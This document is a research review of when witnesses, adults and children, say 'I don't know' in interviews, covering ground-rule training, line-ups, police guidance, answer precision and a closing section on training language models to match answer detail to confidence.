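| Group | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: don't know | Unanswerable: rejected | Unanswerable: made up | Unanswerable: don't know |
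| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 4.43 | 2.72 | 2.84 | 4.86 | 2.02 | 3.12 |
| Control | 4.60 | 3.26 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Warned | 4.79 | 2.52 | 2.69 | 4.33 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Control | 5.25 | 2.71 | 2.04 | 5.04 | 3.31 | 1.65 |

The training cut made-up answers to unanswerable questions by a third. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, so the average trained student made up fewer answers than roughly 73% of the control group. Trained students said "don't know" to these questions as often as the control group did. Instead of making something up, they more often said that the detail had not been there.

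On answerable questions, they said "don't know" slightly more often than the control group, and gave 0.5 fewer wrong answers and 0.2 fewer correct ones. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and Scoboria and colleagues conclude that the training did no harm. The samples are too small to be sure, but even if the drop in correct answers is real, most interviewers would probably accept it.

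The warning also made people say "don't know" more often, but with little benefit. On answerable questions, the warned students gave 0.5 fewer correct answers and 0.2 fewer wrong ones, almost exactly as if they had skipped questions at random. On unanswerable questions, most of their extra "don't know" responses replaced correct rejections rather than made-up answers. If the warning had only made people stricter about what they answered, they should have dropped mainly their weakest answers, as the students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments did.

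An interviewer cares about how many correct answers she gets for each one that a witness makes up about something that wasn't there. Based on the averages in the table, the trained group gave 2.2 correct answers for each made-up one, and its control group gave 1.5. The warned group and its control group both gave 1.6.

There is some reason to doubt that the training increased rejections, though. The two control groups were treated the same way, but one rejected 3.9 unanswerable questions and the other 5.0, a difference larger than the apparent effect of the training. The second control group also rejected more than the trained group did. The drop in made-up answers seems more reliable, because the trained group gave fewer of them than either control group.

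The training has also worked in another laboratory. *It was not mentioned* (Skopicz-Radkiewicz, Derda and Niedźwieńska, 2023) compared the training with an instruction to report more strictly, and the trained group did best on unanswerable questions. The strict instruction also helped more than the 2013 warning had. *Review of From memory access to memory reports* (Higham, 2023), an examiner's report on the thesis that contains this study, notes that people given the strict instruction reported less incorrect information than the control group without reporting less correct information.

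It isn't clear why the training works. Skopicz-Radkiewicz (2023) expected it to improve monitoring, but her results contradicted this. Higham suggests that monitoring may already have been too good to improve. The training may instead change what people think the interviewer wants from them. In a second experiment, some participants could choose a reply stating that the detail had not been shown. This option helped on its own, and adding the training helped further. The 2013 warning may have failed because it told people that some questions might not have an answer but didn't give them a way to say so.

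Skopicz-Radkiewicz and colleagues think the further improvement shows that the training does more than alert people to unanswerable questions. Higham isn't convinced, because people may stop noticing the option after a few questions and the training could make them notice it again. He also criticizes the size of the first experiment. Its planners assumed an effect of 0.83 standard deviations, taken from the 2013 paper. Higham calculates that they would have needed 252 people to detect a medium-sized effect, almost three times as many as their plan required. The 0.83 is probably the 2013 paper's figure for accuracy on unanswerable questions, but a table in that paper gives only 0.73.

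Warnings may work better when the questions contain false details. *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events* (Earhart, Brubacher and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Chambers and Zaragoza in which students filled in a misleading questionnaire about a filmed crime. Students warned about "tricky questions" were less likely to agree that they had seen the false details, even if the warning came after the questionnaire. A false detail gives people something specific to check against their memory, whereas an open question about something that never happened gives them nothing to check until they come up with an answer.

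### Practicing the rule in a longer interview

Earhart and colleagues' own experiment avoided two common weaknesses of this research, student samples and filmed crimes. They interviewed 117 adults in Canada and Australia, half of them aged 18 to 40 and half over 60, about events from their own lives, such as weddings, funerals and serious injuries. Some participants heard three ground rules: say so if you don't know, say so if you don't understand, and correct the interviewer if she makes a mistake. Others heard the rules and practiced them. For the don't-know rule, for example, the interviewer asked what they would say if she asked what they ate for lunch on a particular day years earlier. A control group heard no rules.

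The interviewers deliberately included questions that required the person to use one of the rules. They used obscure words such as "crebrity" (frequency), got details wrong, or asked when the last guest had left a wedding that the person had left early.

| Group | Don't-know answers per interview | Share of mistakes and obscure words challenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 0.68 | 46% |
| Rules stated | 0.74 | 57% |
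| Rules stated and practiced | 1.15 | 66% |

People who practiced the rules used them more often than the control group did, and the difference was reliable. Hearing the rules without practice made no reliable difference and barely changed the number of don't-know answers. One reason may be that people don't pay much attention to such statements. At the end of the interview, only 48% of those who had received the rules could recall the one about saying "don't know". Research on children had already found that practice helps.

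Earlier work had suggested that older people answer too readily, so Earhart and colleagues expected them to benefit more, but found no such difference.

The experiment can't show whether practice made people more accurate, because nobody could check what had happened at the weddings and funerals. The extra "don't know" answers, which averaged half of one per interview, might have replaced guesses or correct memories. An earlier experiment by Ali and colleagues used the same rules with a film, so it could measure accuracy. Practice helped people reject problematic questions that offered a choice of answers, but it didn't change overall accuracy, which was already about 90%.

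Both experiments used careful interviews with few bad questions, which left little for the rules to improve. Police interviews often contain many closed and suggestive questions, so the rules might help more there, but this has not been tested.

### Identifying a suspect

A mistaken identification can do more damage than most wrong answers to questions, because it can help convict an innocent person. In The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine for trial consultants, the psychologists Nathan Weber and Tim Perfect describe two experiments they published in 2012. Participants watched a video of a crime and later either judged a single photograph (420 people) or looked at a line-up of six (439 people). The culprit appeared in half of the tests, and the researchers told everyone that he might not be there.

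With the single photograph, some participants could click only "yes" or "no", some also had a "don't know" button, and some typed a reply in their own words. Of those who had the button, 19% used it, while only 2% of those who typed a reply wrote that they didn't know. This fits Scoboria and Fisico's finding that people rarely answer "don't know" unless someone points out that they can.

The "don't know" option made both identifications and rejections more accurate, with the single photograph and with the line-up. Participants correctly identified the culprit as often with the option as without it, so it seems to have removed mainly wrong decisions. In the line-up experiment, however, fewer people correctly rejected a line-up without the culprit, because some who would have done so chose "don't know" instead.

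Weber and Perfect consider this loss unimportant, since the witness doesn't pick the innocent suspect in either case. But a suspect's lawyer would rather have a witness who says "he isn't there" than one who can't decide. Jonathan Vallano and Steve Charman, commenting on the article, cite earlier research in which witnesses said "don't know" more often when the suspect was innocent, so a don't-know answer is still weak evidence in the suspect's favor.

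Vallano and Charman are more cautious about the claim that the "don't know" option doesn't reduce correct identifications. Early research on sequential line-ups, in which witnesses see the faces one at a time, also found fewer false identifications and no loss of correct ones, but later reviews of many studies did find a loss. Most changes to line-ups that reduce false identifications also reduce correct ones. Only about 27 people used the "don't know" button in the photograph experiment, and probably around half were looking at the real culprit, so Weber and Perfect could easily have missed a small loss. Charman and a colleague also found fewer false identifications without a loss of correct ones, even with instructions that pushed witnesses to choose someone, but their study was still unpublished at the time.

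Police could instead ask witnesses how confident they are and discount hesitant identifications. Weber and Perfect object that witnesses usually rate their confidence after they have chosen, when they have begun to look for reasons they were right. They give the example of Jennifer Thompson, who took four to five minutes to mistakenly identify Ronald Cotton as her rapist and later said she was absolutely certain. Witnesses get a don't-know option before they choose, but it can help only if they are still uncertain at that point.

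### What police guidance advises

The College of Policing (2020), the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells officers in its guideline *Allowing uncertainty* not to push witnesses who can't be specific. It also repeats existing guidance to explain to witnesses that they may say "I don't know" or "I don't understand". If officers have an operational reason to press for a more precise answer, they should ask how sure the witness is and record the vaguer answer too.

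The College rates the research behind the guideline as moderate. For don't-know answers, it relies on three experiments with students, in which accuracy improved, particularly after a delay. It lists no evidence from police practice. The rest of the research summary is about how precise an answer should be.

The students in these experiments lost nothing by being wrong, so the advice could have a different effect when the stakes are high. A witness to a serious crime may already be reluctant to say anything she isn't sure of. If so, encouraging her further to say "I don't know" would mostly remove answers she is fairly confident in, many of them correct. But a witness who feels pressure to help the police may guess more than the students did, and the advice would then remove more wrong answers. An officer could get some idea of which kind of witness he is interviewing by asking how sure she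 is of her answers.

The tip also involves only telling witnesses that they may say "don't know", which made no reliable difference in Earhart and colleagues' interviews. And officers don't always tell them. Scoboria and colleagues cite a survey of Scottish police in which most officers considered ground rules important when interviewing children, but only a quarter said they always explained them.

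## Children, and why the instruction needs practice

Children often answer unanswerable questions. *Does It Help, Hurt, or Something Else?*, by London, Hall and Lytle, describes a 1980 experiment in which Hughes and Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions like "Is red heavier than yellow?" The five-year-olds answered 87.5% of the time and the seven-year-olds every time.

Waterman, Blades and Spencer found in 2000 that children answered the large majority of nonsensical yes/no questions, such as "Is a box louder than a knee?", but said "don't know" to nonsensical open questions, such as "Where do circles live?" In a later session the children judged 92% of the yes/no questions to be silly, as Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues (2014) note in *An Examination of 'Don't Know' Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children*. So these children could often see that a question had no answer,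 and something else made them answer it. If children couldn't see this, telling them that they may say "I don't know" would do little good.

### Why children answer

Adults who question children usually know the answers already. Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015), in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children*, give examples such as "Where did we go this morning?" and "What kind of animal is this?" After years of such questions, children learn that adults expect an answer and will correct a wrong one. A six-year-old therefore has little reason to suspect that a police officer who asks what happened last Tuesday doesn't know.

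In *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004) tested whether children answer differently when the interviewer has seen the event in question. They staged an event for 149 children aged five to nine, with the interviewer present for some of the children and absent for the others. She then asked yes/no questions and "wh-" questions (who, what, where and so on), half of which the children had no way of answering. All groups did well on the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, children were more likely to say "don't know" if the interviewer had missed the event. Both groups should have known the same amount about the event, so the difference probably came from what they thought the interviewer wanted.

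This is a reason for interviewers to tell a child that they weren't there. Many guidelines recommend it, but only 8% of interviewers did so in the British police interviews that Earhart and colleagues studied.

Children also said "don't know" more often to unanswerable wh- questions than to unanswerable yes/no questions. A yes/no question supplies the possible answers, so a child can pick one without searching her memory. Brubacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Rohwer, Kloo and Perner that shows how much having possible answers to choose from affects young children. Children aged two to seven had to say whether they knew which toy was in a box. When they had seen no toys beforehand, even the younger children were very good at admitting they didn't know. When they had seen two toys and one was then hidden in the box, the younger children often guessed (70%), while six- and seven-year-olds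 rarely did (6%).

The younger children apparently assumed that they knew an answer if one came to mind. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, this is a failure of monitoring, and permission to say "I don't know" is unlikely to fix it. Answering a silly question to please an adult is a problem of control instead.

London and colleagues' own experiment shows that closed questions can produce unreliable evidence. They asked 94 children aged three to five about an event from the week before. Some questions offered two options, one of them right, such as "Did you play with a doll or a monkey?" The three-year-olds picked the right option 50% of the time and the wrong one 46%, about what they would have achieved by chance. The five-year-olds picked the right one 71% of the time and the wrong one 18%. If their wrong picks were blind guesses, about as many of their right picks were guesses too, so perhaps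 18 of the 71 percentage points were luck. Across all ages, the children said "don't know" to only 4% of these questions.

Half the children could also choose "something else", an option that many American interviewers add so that children aren't limited to the two choices given. When both of those choices were wrong, the extra option raised correct answers from 15% to 31%. But on questions the children couldn't answer, such as whether the researcher's father was a firefighter or a doctor, most replies were speculation with or without it. An extra option did help adults in Skopicz-Radkiewicz's experiment, but they could choose to answer that the film hadn't shown the detail. "Something else" still implies that there is an answer, which the interviewer then asks for.

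Wh- questions are not always safe either. A child who has no idea what colour a car was can still easily think of a colour, and the same goes for numbers. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Language development in children*, most of the questions children get when they testify are closed ones that need only a "yes" or "no".

### Telling children they may say "don't know"

In most experiments, children say "I don't know" more often if an interviewer encourages it. In several of the studies that Earhart and colleagues review, the increase occurred only on misleading questions. Similarly, when Roebers and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, children said "don't know" more often to unanswerable questions, so they have at least some of the ability that Koriat and Goldsmith's students showed.

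The most encouraging result comes from Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*. Six- and eight-year-olds took part in a classroom event and later answered questions about it. An instruction before the interview led the younger children to say "don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions without reducing the number of answerable ones they got right.

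In a second experiment, Waterman and Blades let some children tell the story in their own words before questioning them. These children said "don't know" to more of the unanswerable yes/no questions. The younger ones also gave more correct answers to answerable questions, which a stricter response criterion can't explain. Telling the story first must have improved something that happens before a child decides whether to answer, perhaps by bringing back more of the event or by showing the children which parts they didn't remember. It seems to be the better of the two methods when a child is willing to talk, and an interviewer can use both.

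### A cost in correct answers

The clearest evidence that the instruction can do harm comes from younger children. McWilliams, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children*, ran two studies with a total of 301 maltreated children aged four to seven. Children like these are the ones investigators most often need to interview. The children watched videos and answered wh- questions about details that the videos either had or hadn't shown. A question about a detail that wasn't shown might ask what colour someone's hat was when nobody wore a hat. The best reply to such a question is to correct the interviewer, and the next best is to say "I don't know".

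In the first study, one group of children practiced saying "I don't know", a second practiced and also promised aloud to say it when they didn't know, and a control group got no instruction. The second study compared the don't-know instruction, an instruction to correct the interviewer's mistakes, both, and neither.

The abstract reports that don't-know instructions reduced both wrong and correct answers. Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews* quotes the paper's discussion, where the results are more mixed:

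| | Details the video showed | Details the video did not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First study | Slightly fewer wrong answers (not statistically reliable), no fewer correct ones | Fewer corrections of the interviewer |
| Second study | Fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones, with effects of similar size | Fewer corrections when children got both instructions |

The second study had the larger sample, so its results on true details deserve more weight. McWilliams and colleagues conclude that the children had become more inclined to say "I don't know", whether or not they knew the answer. The warned adults in Scoboria's 2013 experiment showed much the same pattern.

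Most of the correct answers that disappeared probably came from the children's memory rather than lucky guesses, because a blind guess at a wh- question is usually wrong, except perhaps on colours and numbers.

The missing corrections are a different kind of loss. A child who says "I don't know" when asked about a hat that didn't exist hasn't made anything up, and most scoring rules wouldn't count her answer as an error. But the interviewer still believes there was a hat. In a real case, an interviewer who is wrong about what happened may base further questions on that mistake.

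In both studies, children guessed more on questions about colour and number than on other wh- questions. In the first study, they were less likely to respond to these questions by pointing out that a false detail hadn't been there. They also said "don't know" less often when the details were true, but this did no harm because they got more of those questions right. In the second study, where the two types of question covered closely matched content, children were less likely to say "don't know" to colour and number questions about false details, and gave more wrong answers to them when they had no instruction.

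The instruction had a larger effect on the other wh- questions, where answers come to mind less easily, but the effect was that children correctly corrected the interviewer less often. McWilliams and colleagues had expected the instruction to help most on these questions.

The additions to the instruction didn't help. Children who promised aloud to say "I don't know" did no better than children who only practiced, although earlier research had found that young children keep a promise not to cheat more often if they say it aloud. Telling children to correct the interviewer as well didn't bring back the lost corrections.

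It's hard to say why these results are worse than Waterman and Blades's. The children were younger on average and had suffered maltreatment. They had also watched a video instead of taking part in an event, so their memories may have been weaker. No experiment has separated these possible causes. McWilliams and colleagues hesitate to advise interviewers against the instruction, partly because it has worked with older children and with children who hadn't suffered maltreatment.

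### Practicing the rule

Many interview protocols have children practice the rule before the real questions start. The interviewer explains that "I don't know" is a good answer when the child doesn't know, and then asks something the child can't know, typically "What is my dog's name?" If the child says "I don't know", the interviewer confirms that this was right. If the child guesses, she explains the rule again. She then asks something the child does know, such as whether the child has a dog, and confirms that the child should answer questions like this one.

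A child could get the first practice question right by deciding to say "I don't know" to everything. That strategy fails on the second question, which she can answer, so she learns that the right reply depends on what she knows. Developers who train language models to abstain mix known and unknown questions for the same reason.

According to Earhart and colleagues, the instruction has helped most in studies where children practiced on unanswerable questions, such as those by Saywitz and Moan-Hardie in 1994 and by Gee, Gregory and Pipe in 1999. They cite the same two studies for the claim that a counter-example helps prevent overuse of "don't know". Studies without practice, including those by Peterson and Grant in 2001 and by Ellis and colleagues in 2003, found little or no effect. But the studies with and without practice also differed in other ways. Ellis and colleagues tested preschoolers,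 who would probably have gained less from the instruction with or without practice.

Danby and colleagues directly compared children aged five to nine who practiced the rule with children who only heard it. Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019) report in *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* that the children who practiced said "I don't know" more often during the interview, but their accounts were no more accurate. Practice had a similar effect on the adults who talked about weddings and funerals. It reliably gets people to use the rule, but the evidence that they use it on the right questions is much weaker.

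Brown and colleagues looked at whether children who do well in practice later apply the rule. They taught 99 children, 44 of them with intellectual disabilities, to tell the truth, say "I don't know" when appropriate, and correct the interviewer. The children had one practice question per rule, and a second if they got the first wrong. The interviewer then asked about a first-aid lesson they had taken part in at school a week earlier.

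Fifty-six percent of the children got the first practice question right for all three rules. During the interview, each child gave an average of 10.4 replies such as "don't know", "not sure" or "don't understand", and corrected the interviewer an average of 1.2 times. Performance on the don't-know practice question didn't predict how many of these replies a child gave. Children who did better in practice also gave more accurate accounts, but level of development was the best predictor of accuracy, so practice performance and accuracy may both largely reflect a child's maturity. Since every child got the instruction, the study can't show whether it helped.

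The interviewer ended with 16 suggestive questions, and children who said "don't know" more often got fewer of them right. This sounds worse than it is, because Brown and colleagues measured quantity, and a don't-know answer scores no higher than a wrong one on that measure.

The dog question may be too easy. No dog's name comes to a child's mind as a memory, so the question is like the toy box when children have seen nothing, where even the youngest admit they don't know. Interview questions are difficult when something does come to mind, so one would expect practice to work better if it resembled the interview more closely. *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, a thesis from Wellington, New Zealand, tested this with four kinds of practice that differed in how closely they matched the interview. For the don't-know rule, the kind of practice made no significant difference to how children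 handled difficult questions. Only the control group, which had neither instruction nor practice, differed from the others.

Practice may be useful even if it doesn't change what a child does. McWilliams and colleagues point out that a child who eagerly guesses the dog's name has given the interviewer a warning. The interviewer can then avoid questions whose answers are easy to guess, and treat the child's answers to any she does ask with more caution.

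In the latest review, *Research on the use of ground rules in interviews with children*, Brubacher and Brown (2026) recommend practice but acknowledge that ground rules have limits, particularly with younger children. They put more weight on asking the right questions in the rest of the interview, and call for research on how to make the instructions work better. Interview guidance now includes ground rules. For example, Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* lists them as a typical part of an evidence-based interview.

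### What happened in 76 police interviews

Earhart and colleagues studied the effect of the instruction in real investigations. They used transcripts of 76 interviews from 13 police forces in England and Wales, recorded between 1994 and 1997, in which police officers and social workers questioned children aged 4 to 13 about suspected sexual abuse. In 38 of the interviews, the interviewer had told the child that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. The researchers matched each of these with an interview that lacked the instruction, based on the child's age and the circumstances of the case. None of the children had practiced following the instruction.

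| | Instruction | No instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't-know answers per interview | 7.05 | 7.08 |
| Share of don't-know answers that the interviewer rejected | 31% | 27% |
| Share of follow-up questions that the child then answered | 85% | 73% |

The number of don't-know answers was practically identical. But it varied so much among children, from 0 to 33, that the study could have missed a true difference of two or three per interview. None of the other differences in the table was statistically reliable.

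Children said "I don't know" to about 6% of what interviewers said to them, and the rate again varied with the form of the question. It was 8% for wh- questions about things they had already mentioned and 4% for questions that offered a yes/no or other choice. Younger children said it as often as older ones, but those aged seven and over added a tentative answer about a quarter of the time, as in "I don't know, but I think it was before Christmas". The youngest hardly ever did this.

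Interviewers rejected nearly 30% of the don't-know answers. Usually they kept asking about the same thing, but in 7% of cases they criticized the answer, showed they didn't believe it, or suggested what the answer might be. Their next question was narrower or more suggestive 69% of the time, of the same type 26%, and more open 5%. The children answered 81% of these follow-ups, even though they had just said they didn't know. Multiplying the averages gives one or two such answers per interview.

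Some of those answers may have been true, but nobody knows what happened to these children in enough detail to check. A yes/no question can help a child remember something that an open question didn't bring to mind, just as students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments got more questions right when they could choose from a list. But both formats also make guessing easier, and the interviewer can't tell whether a child recognized the answer or guessed.

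Earhart and colleagues suggest two reasons why the instruction had no effect. The children hadn't practiced it, and interviewers who gave it went on to reject don't-know answers as often as interviewers who hadn't given it. A child who is told that "I don't know" is fine, says it, and then gets the same question in a narrower form will probably conclude that it isn't fine. Interviewers in laboratory studies are under no pressure to get the information, so they seldom contradict the instruction in this way. Both explanations are plausible, but the transcripts can't separate them, because no child had practiced and nearly all the interviewers behaved alike.

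Earhart and colleagues found that children who gave more don't-know answers also gave slightly more details, after allowing for interview length and how much each child spoke, though the link was weak. This gives no support to the idea that "I don't know" means "I don't want to talk about it", a belief that may lead interviewers to push. However, the study included only interviews in which the child had made an allegation, and 83% of the children did so in response to the first question. Few were reluctant to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about children who are.

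These were also fairly poor interviews, with few open questions, and practice has changed since the 1990s, so the instruction may have more or less effect today. Either way, interviewers could easily stop contradicting it. The StepWise Guidelines, an interview protocol that Brubacher and colleagues describe, advise interviewers to praise a child as soon as she follows a rule, by telling her that they only want to hear what she remembers. This takes only a few seconds, and it comes when the child can see what the rule means.

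### When a guess becomes a memory

A forced guess can also do damage after the interview. Suppose an interviewer asks whether a car was blue or green, and a child who never noticed the car says green. When someone asks her again a month later, she may remember the word "green" but forget that she guessed it, and so conclude that she saw a green car.

Earhart and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers made people answer misleading questions by choosing between two options. Both adults and children repeated the misleading details at a second interview and recalled their guesses as part of the event. Pezdek, Sperry and Owens found that people's confidence in these false memories could grow over time. Children may be at greater risk because outside information influences their memories more than it influences adults' memories. Police and social workers also often interview the same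 child more than once.

By the second interview, permission to say "I don't know" may come too late. The child's answer now feels like a memory. Like the people who were sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she has no reason to withhold it. She would also tell the same story in both interviews, which an investigator might well take as a sign that it is true.

This complicates Koriat and Goldsmith's suggestion that investigators who need leads early in a case might do better to stop witnesses from screening their answers. Besides adding wrong leads to check, unscreened answers could affect any later testimony, because some of a witness's early guesses may become part of what she remembers.

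## Coarser answers as an alternative to silence

A witness who isn't sure that a car crashed at 6:20 can say "between 6:00 and 7:00" or "early evening" instead of "I don't know". These answers are less likely to be wrong than "6:20". Psychologists call the precision of an answer its grain size, and they describe precise answers as fine-grained and vague ones as coarse-grained.

People give coarser answers without being prompted. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, recount a study by Fisher in which people's statements about a filmed robbery were as accurate after 40 days as they had been soon after the film. This surprised Fisher until he found that the later statements were much vaguer, so measuring only their accuracy had hidden the forgetting.

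### Choosing a level of detail

A witness wants to be both right and informative. "Between noon and midnight" is safe but of little use to a detective. Goldsmith and Koriat propose that she satisfices, giving the most precise answer that still reaches her response criterion. She could instead weigh each answer's chance of being right against its value to the detective and choose the one that is worth most on average.

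Suppose she has three candidate answers, with these assumed probabilities and values:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Value if right | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "6:20" | 40% | 10 | 4.0 |
| "Between 6:00 and 7:00" | 85% | 5 | 4.25 |
| "Early evening" | 95% | 2 | 1.9 |

With a criterion of 80%, she says "between 6:00 and 7:00". With a criterion of 30% she would say "6:20", and with 90% she would say "early evening". Weighing the values also leads to "between 6:00 and 7:00". But if her confidence in that answer falls to 75%, satisficing at 80% leads to the coarser "early evening", while weighing the values leads to the more precise "6:20", because the one-hour answer is now worth only 3.75.

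Experimental evidence supports the satisficing account. In a 2002 study that Goldsmith and Koriat describe, people answered general-knowledge questions at two levels of detail, such as a 3-year and a 10-year period for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. They then chose which of the two answers they would give as an expert witness. They chose the narrow answer about 40% of the time. About half of those narrow answers were right, compared with 20% of the narrow answers they passed over. Overall, 60% of their chosen answers were right, compared with 30% if they had always given the narrow answer and 75% if they had always given the wide one.

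Their choices depended mostly on how sure they were of the narrow answer. Their confidence in the wide answer hardly mattered, although it should have if they were comparing the value of the two. They did respond to incentives: their estimated criterion fell from 74% to 58% when a correct narrow answer earned five times as much as a correct wide one, instead of twice as much.

### Detail after a day and a week

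*Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky, 2005) tested whether people can make up for forgetting by giving less precise answers. Seventy-two students read a fictitious police interview about an argument in a pub and a later assault. They answered 22 questions about quantities, either immediately, a day later or a week later. For each question they gave an exact answer and an interval of fixed width, such as a victim's weight to the kilogram and to within 10 kilograms. They then chose which of the two to give the investigator, and they had to answer every question.

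| | At once | After a day | After a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact answers, correct | 58% | 30% | 21% |
| Intervals, correct | 76% | 58% | 50% |
| Chosen answers, correct | 71% | 49% | 45% |
| Intervals as a share of chosen answers | 43% | 61% | 75% |

Over all three delays, choosing the level of detail raised students' accuracy from 36% to 55%, or about four more right answers out of 22. The averages imply that students also replaced about two correct exact answers with intervals. These replacements lost less information than silence would have, because an investigator who hears "70 to 80 kilos" still learns something true.

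But accuracy fell sharply after a day, even though the students switched to intervals more often. Part of the drop was unavoidable, since even the intervals were right only 58% of the time by then. The students had also become more overconfident. Their confidence in their exact answers exceeded their accuracy by 16 points on the immediate test and by 32 points a day later. Their criterion stayed at around 80%, but they would have needed a stricter criterion to stay as accurate.

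In a second experiment, 48 students could make their intervals as wide as they liked, though wider ones earned less. Accuracy still fell from 76% to 58% after a day. On questions where a wrong answer cost ten shekels instead of one, the students gave vaguer answers but were not right more often.

Goldsmith and colleagues explain this with a question about how many beers a man drank. A student who thinks it was six but isn't sure might say "between five and seven", when the answer is four. She can withhold a wrong answer if she notices that it is probably wrong, but to correct it by giving a range, she also has to judge how far off it might be, and people are bad at this. Yaniv and Foster asked people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true value, and only 43% of the ranges did. The ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide on average to reach 95%.

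### Asking witnesses for both answers

Witnesses may remember vague but useful details and never mention them. In *Interviewing Witnesses*, Brewer, Vagadia and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on this with 219 people, who watched a video of a bank robbery or a credit card theft. Some then gave both a coarse and a fine answer to each question on a list, such as "light" and "pale blue". They rated their confidence in both answers and marked which one they preferred, but couldn't say "don't know". The others described the event in their own words, some with an adapted Self-Administered Interview, a witness form with open-ended prompts.

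| Experiment | Questions compared | Correct coarse details: both answers required | Correct coarse details: open-ended methods | Correct preferred answers | Correct details of either kind: best open-ended method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robbery, written | 43 | 27.4 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 25.3 | 8.4 |
| Robbery, spoken | 38 | 23.8 | 0.2 to 1.3 | 23.7 | 8.5 |
| Card theft, written | 28 | 16.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 16.3 | 4.9 |

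People hardly ever volunteered a coarse detail, but could give many correct ones when asked. Brewer and colleagues report that the list of questions produced at least five times as many correct details, coarse and fine together, as open-ended methods. This figure overstates the gain, because a witness who correctly says "pale blue" and "light" gets credit twice for the same fact. If we count only the preferred answer to each question, the list produced about three times as many correct details as the best open-ended method.

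It also produced many more wrong details. Judging by the averages, in the first experiment it produced about 17 more correct details than the best open-ended method and about 13 more wrong ones. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, because a witness who has to call a jacket light, medium or dark has a one in three chance of guessing right.

Confidence ratings can help an investigator sort these answers. In the spoken interviews, coarse answers that witnesses gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time. Keeping only those would have left 7.7 correct coarse details per witness out of 23.8, still far more than the open-ended methods produced. But confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy in the third experiment, and Brewer and colleagues can't explain why.

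The comparison also leaves out questions about details that nobody mentioned in the open-ended interviews. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that people may have remembered those details less well, so accuracy on the full list may have been lower. They suggest asking questions about details only after an open-ended interview, to follow up on things the witness has already mentioned. That would avoid asking about the color of a hat she never saw. It would still make her guess when she doesn't know the color, and she may later remember the guess as something she saw. Letting her say "don't know" would reduce that risk, but none of the experiments included that option.

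### Why people prefer silence to a vague answer

A witness may not mention a "light-colored car" because she assumes the police would find it too vague to be useful. Goldsmith and Koriat tested how often people prefer silence even when they can be as vague as they like, using the pub story again but letting people give an interval of any width or say "don't know". People said "don't know" to 18% of the questions, rising from 13% when tested immediately to 24% after a week. They could instead have given an interval that was almost certainly right, such as 0 to 15 for the number of beers the man drank.

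The researchers then returned to these questions and asked people for a range they were completely sure of. The ranges were about half as wide as those from people who had read the story with the numbers blacked out. They also contained the right number more often than ranges of the same width from others who had never seen the numbers. So these people had known something useful when they said "don't know".

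Goldsmith and Koriat therefore add a second threshold to their account. An answer has to be informative enough as well as likely enough to be right, and people say "don't know" when they can't think of one that is both. For example, the witness who can only say that the crash happened in the early evening has nothing to add if the detective already knows that.

When people in further experiments weren't allowed to say "don't know", they tended to give answers that were too precise rather than uselessly vague. This may be because an absurdly vague answer invites ridicule at once, while a wrong one may not be discovered until later, if at all. Listeners encourage excessive precision to some extent. Yaniv and Foster found that people prefer an inflation forecast of 5–6% to one of 0–80%, even if the true figure turns out to be 7%.

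### Training models to be less precise

Language models also tend to give more detail than they can support. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four open models to match the detail in their answers to their confidence. They asked each model 20 times when and where famous people were born and died. If at least 16 of the replies agreed on something, such as the year 1879 for Einstein's birth, that became the training answer, whether or not it was true. If the replies didn't agree even on something vague, the training answer was "I don't know".

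An obvious objection to this is that a model can avoid being wrong by being useless. "Einstein was born in the 19th century" is correct, but few people would be satisfied with it. Ellinger and Groh therefore score answers by how much they narrow things down. A wrong answer gets −1, "I don't know" gets 0, and a correct date that leaves a period of *t* years open gets

log(1000 / *t*) / log(1000 / one day),

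with the day expressed in years. The right century then earns 0.18, the right year 0.54 and the right day 1.

Under this score, a vague answer must be more likely to be right than a precise one to be worth giving. An exact date beats "I don't know" if it is more than 50% likely to be right, but a year has to be at least 65% likely and a century 85%. This encourages models to stay silent rather than give a very vague answer, much as people do.

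The table shows the share of date questions each model got right at any level of detail, followed by its average score times 100. For the middle column, the researchers removed any detail finer than the century from LFM's answers and any detail finer than the year from the other models' answers.

| Model | Before training | Fixed level | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14%, score −73.5 | 87%, score 3.4 | 56%, score 3.5 |
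| Ministral 3 3B | 38%, score −23.8 | 75%, score 15.0 | 70%, score 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61%, score 20.0 | 84%, score 29.3 | 70%, score 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50%, score −2.6 | 83%, score 29.9 | 63%, score 15.5 |

LFM's results show that the objection is serious. Naming only the century raised its share of right answers from 14% to 87%, but by this score the answers were barely better than saying nothing. Training did better than a fixed level for Ministral and Qwen, which suggests that they learned when to be vague. The difference was negligible for LFM, and training did worse for Gemma, the largest model. The comparison was demanding because the researchers picked the fixed level that scored best on the test questions.

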